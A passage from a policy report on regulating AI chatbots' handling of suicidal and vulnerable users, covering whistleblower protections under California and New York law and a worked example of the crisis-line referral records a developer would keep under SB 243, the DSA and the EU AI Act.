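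The law protects employees who report some concerns better than those who report others. SB 53 forbids retaliation for reporting catastrophic risks, but it covers only staff who work on critical safety incidents, so it would rarely help a clinician worried about suicidal users. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of any statute, and under SB 243 a company's failure to maintain a suicide protocol is now such a violation. An employee who reports that a model encourages delusions has no equivalent statute to cite.

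New York's general whistleblower law is broader, because it also covers practices that an employee reasonably believes pose a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A company could voluntarily give all its staff the same protection, wherever they work, and state that it covers concerns about mental-health harm.

Some employees speak publicly only when they leave. Bot Mutiny notes that David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for new models, resigned and criticised the company's culture in The Atlantic. OpenAI responded that it continues to improve its safety measures. His criticism may help outsiders, but a concern raised before release can still change the model.

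### Records a team should be able to produce

Suppose that on 1 July 2027 a developer subject to all these rules makes its chatbot quicker to offer a crisis line. Users are suicidal in 1 million conversations in each half of that year. In the first half, the chatbot offers the line in 1.2 million conversations, and the user is suicidal in 600,000 of them. In the second half, it offers the line in 2 million conversations, and the user is suicidal in 800,000 of them.

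California would receive a single total of 3.2 million referrals. The total would not show that suicidal conversations without a referral fell from 400,000 to 200,000, or that mistaken referrals rose from 600,000 to 1.2 million. To explain whether the change was worthwhile, the team needs more data than the law requires it to report. It should keep similar records for delusions and emotional reliance, because the DSA's risk assessment can cover both.

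| Record | What it would contain in this example | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Each version of the suicide protocol | The old and new settings, the date of the change and the version on the website | SB 243; New York's companion law |
| Referral count | 1.2 million, then 2 million | SB 243's yearly report |
| Checks of the detector | Clinicians' estimates of missed users and mistaken referrals | SB 243's rule on evidence-based methods |
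| Log of notices | Evidence that the three-hourly reminders still appeared | SB 243; New York's companion law |
| Age decisions | Whom the company treated as a minor, and on what evidence | SB 243's duties to known minors |
| Risk assessment | Why the company accepted more mistaken referrals, and how users reacted | DSA |
| Warnings and replies | The compliance head's advice and management's written answer | DSA's compliance function |
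| Audit file | The auditor's opinion and the company's response within a month | DSA |
| Data for researchers | Monthly rates before and after the change, without names or transcripts | DSA |
| Incident file | For each death or serious injury the company learns of, the conversation, the safeguards that operated and the decision whether to report it | EU AI Act |
| Staff concerns | Any objection to the new setting, the outcome, and how the company treated the person who raised it | State whistleblower laws; OpenAI's own policy |
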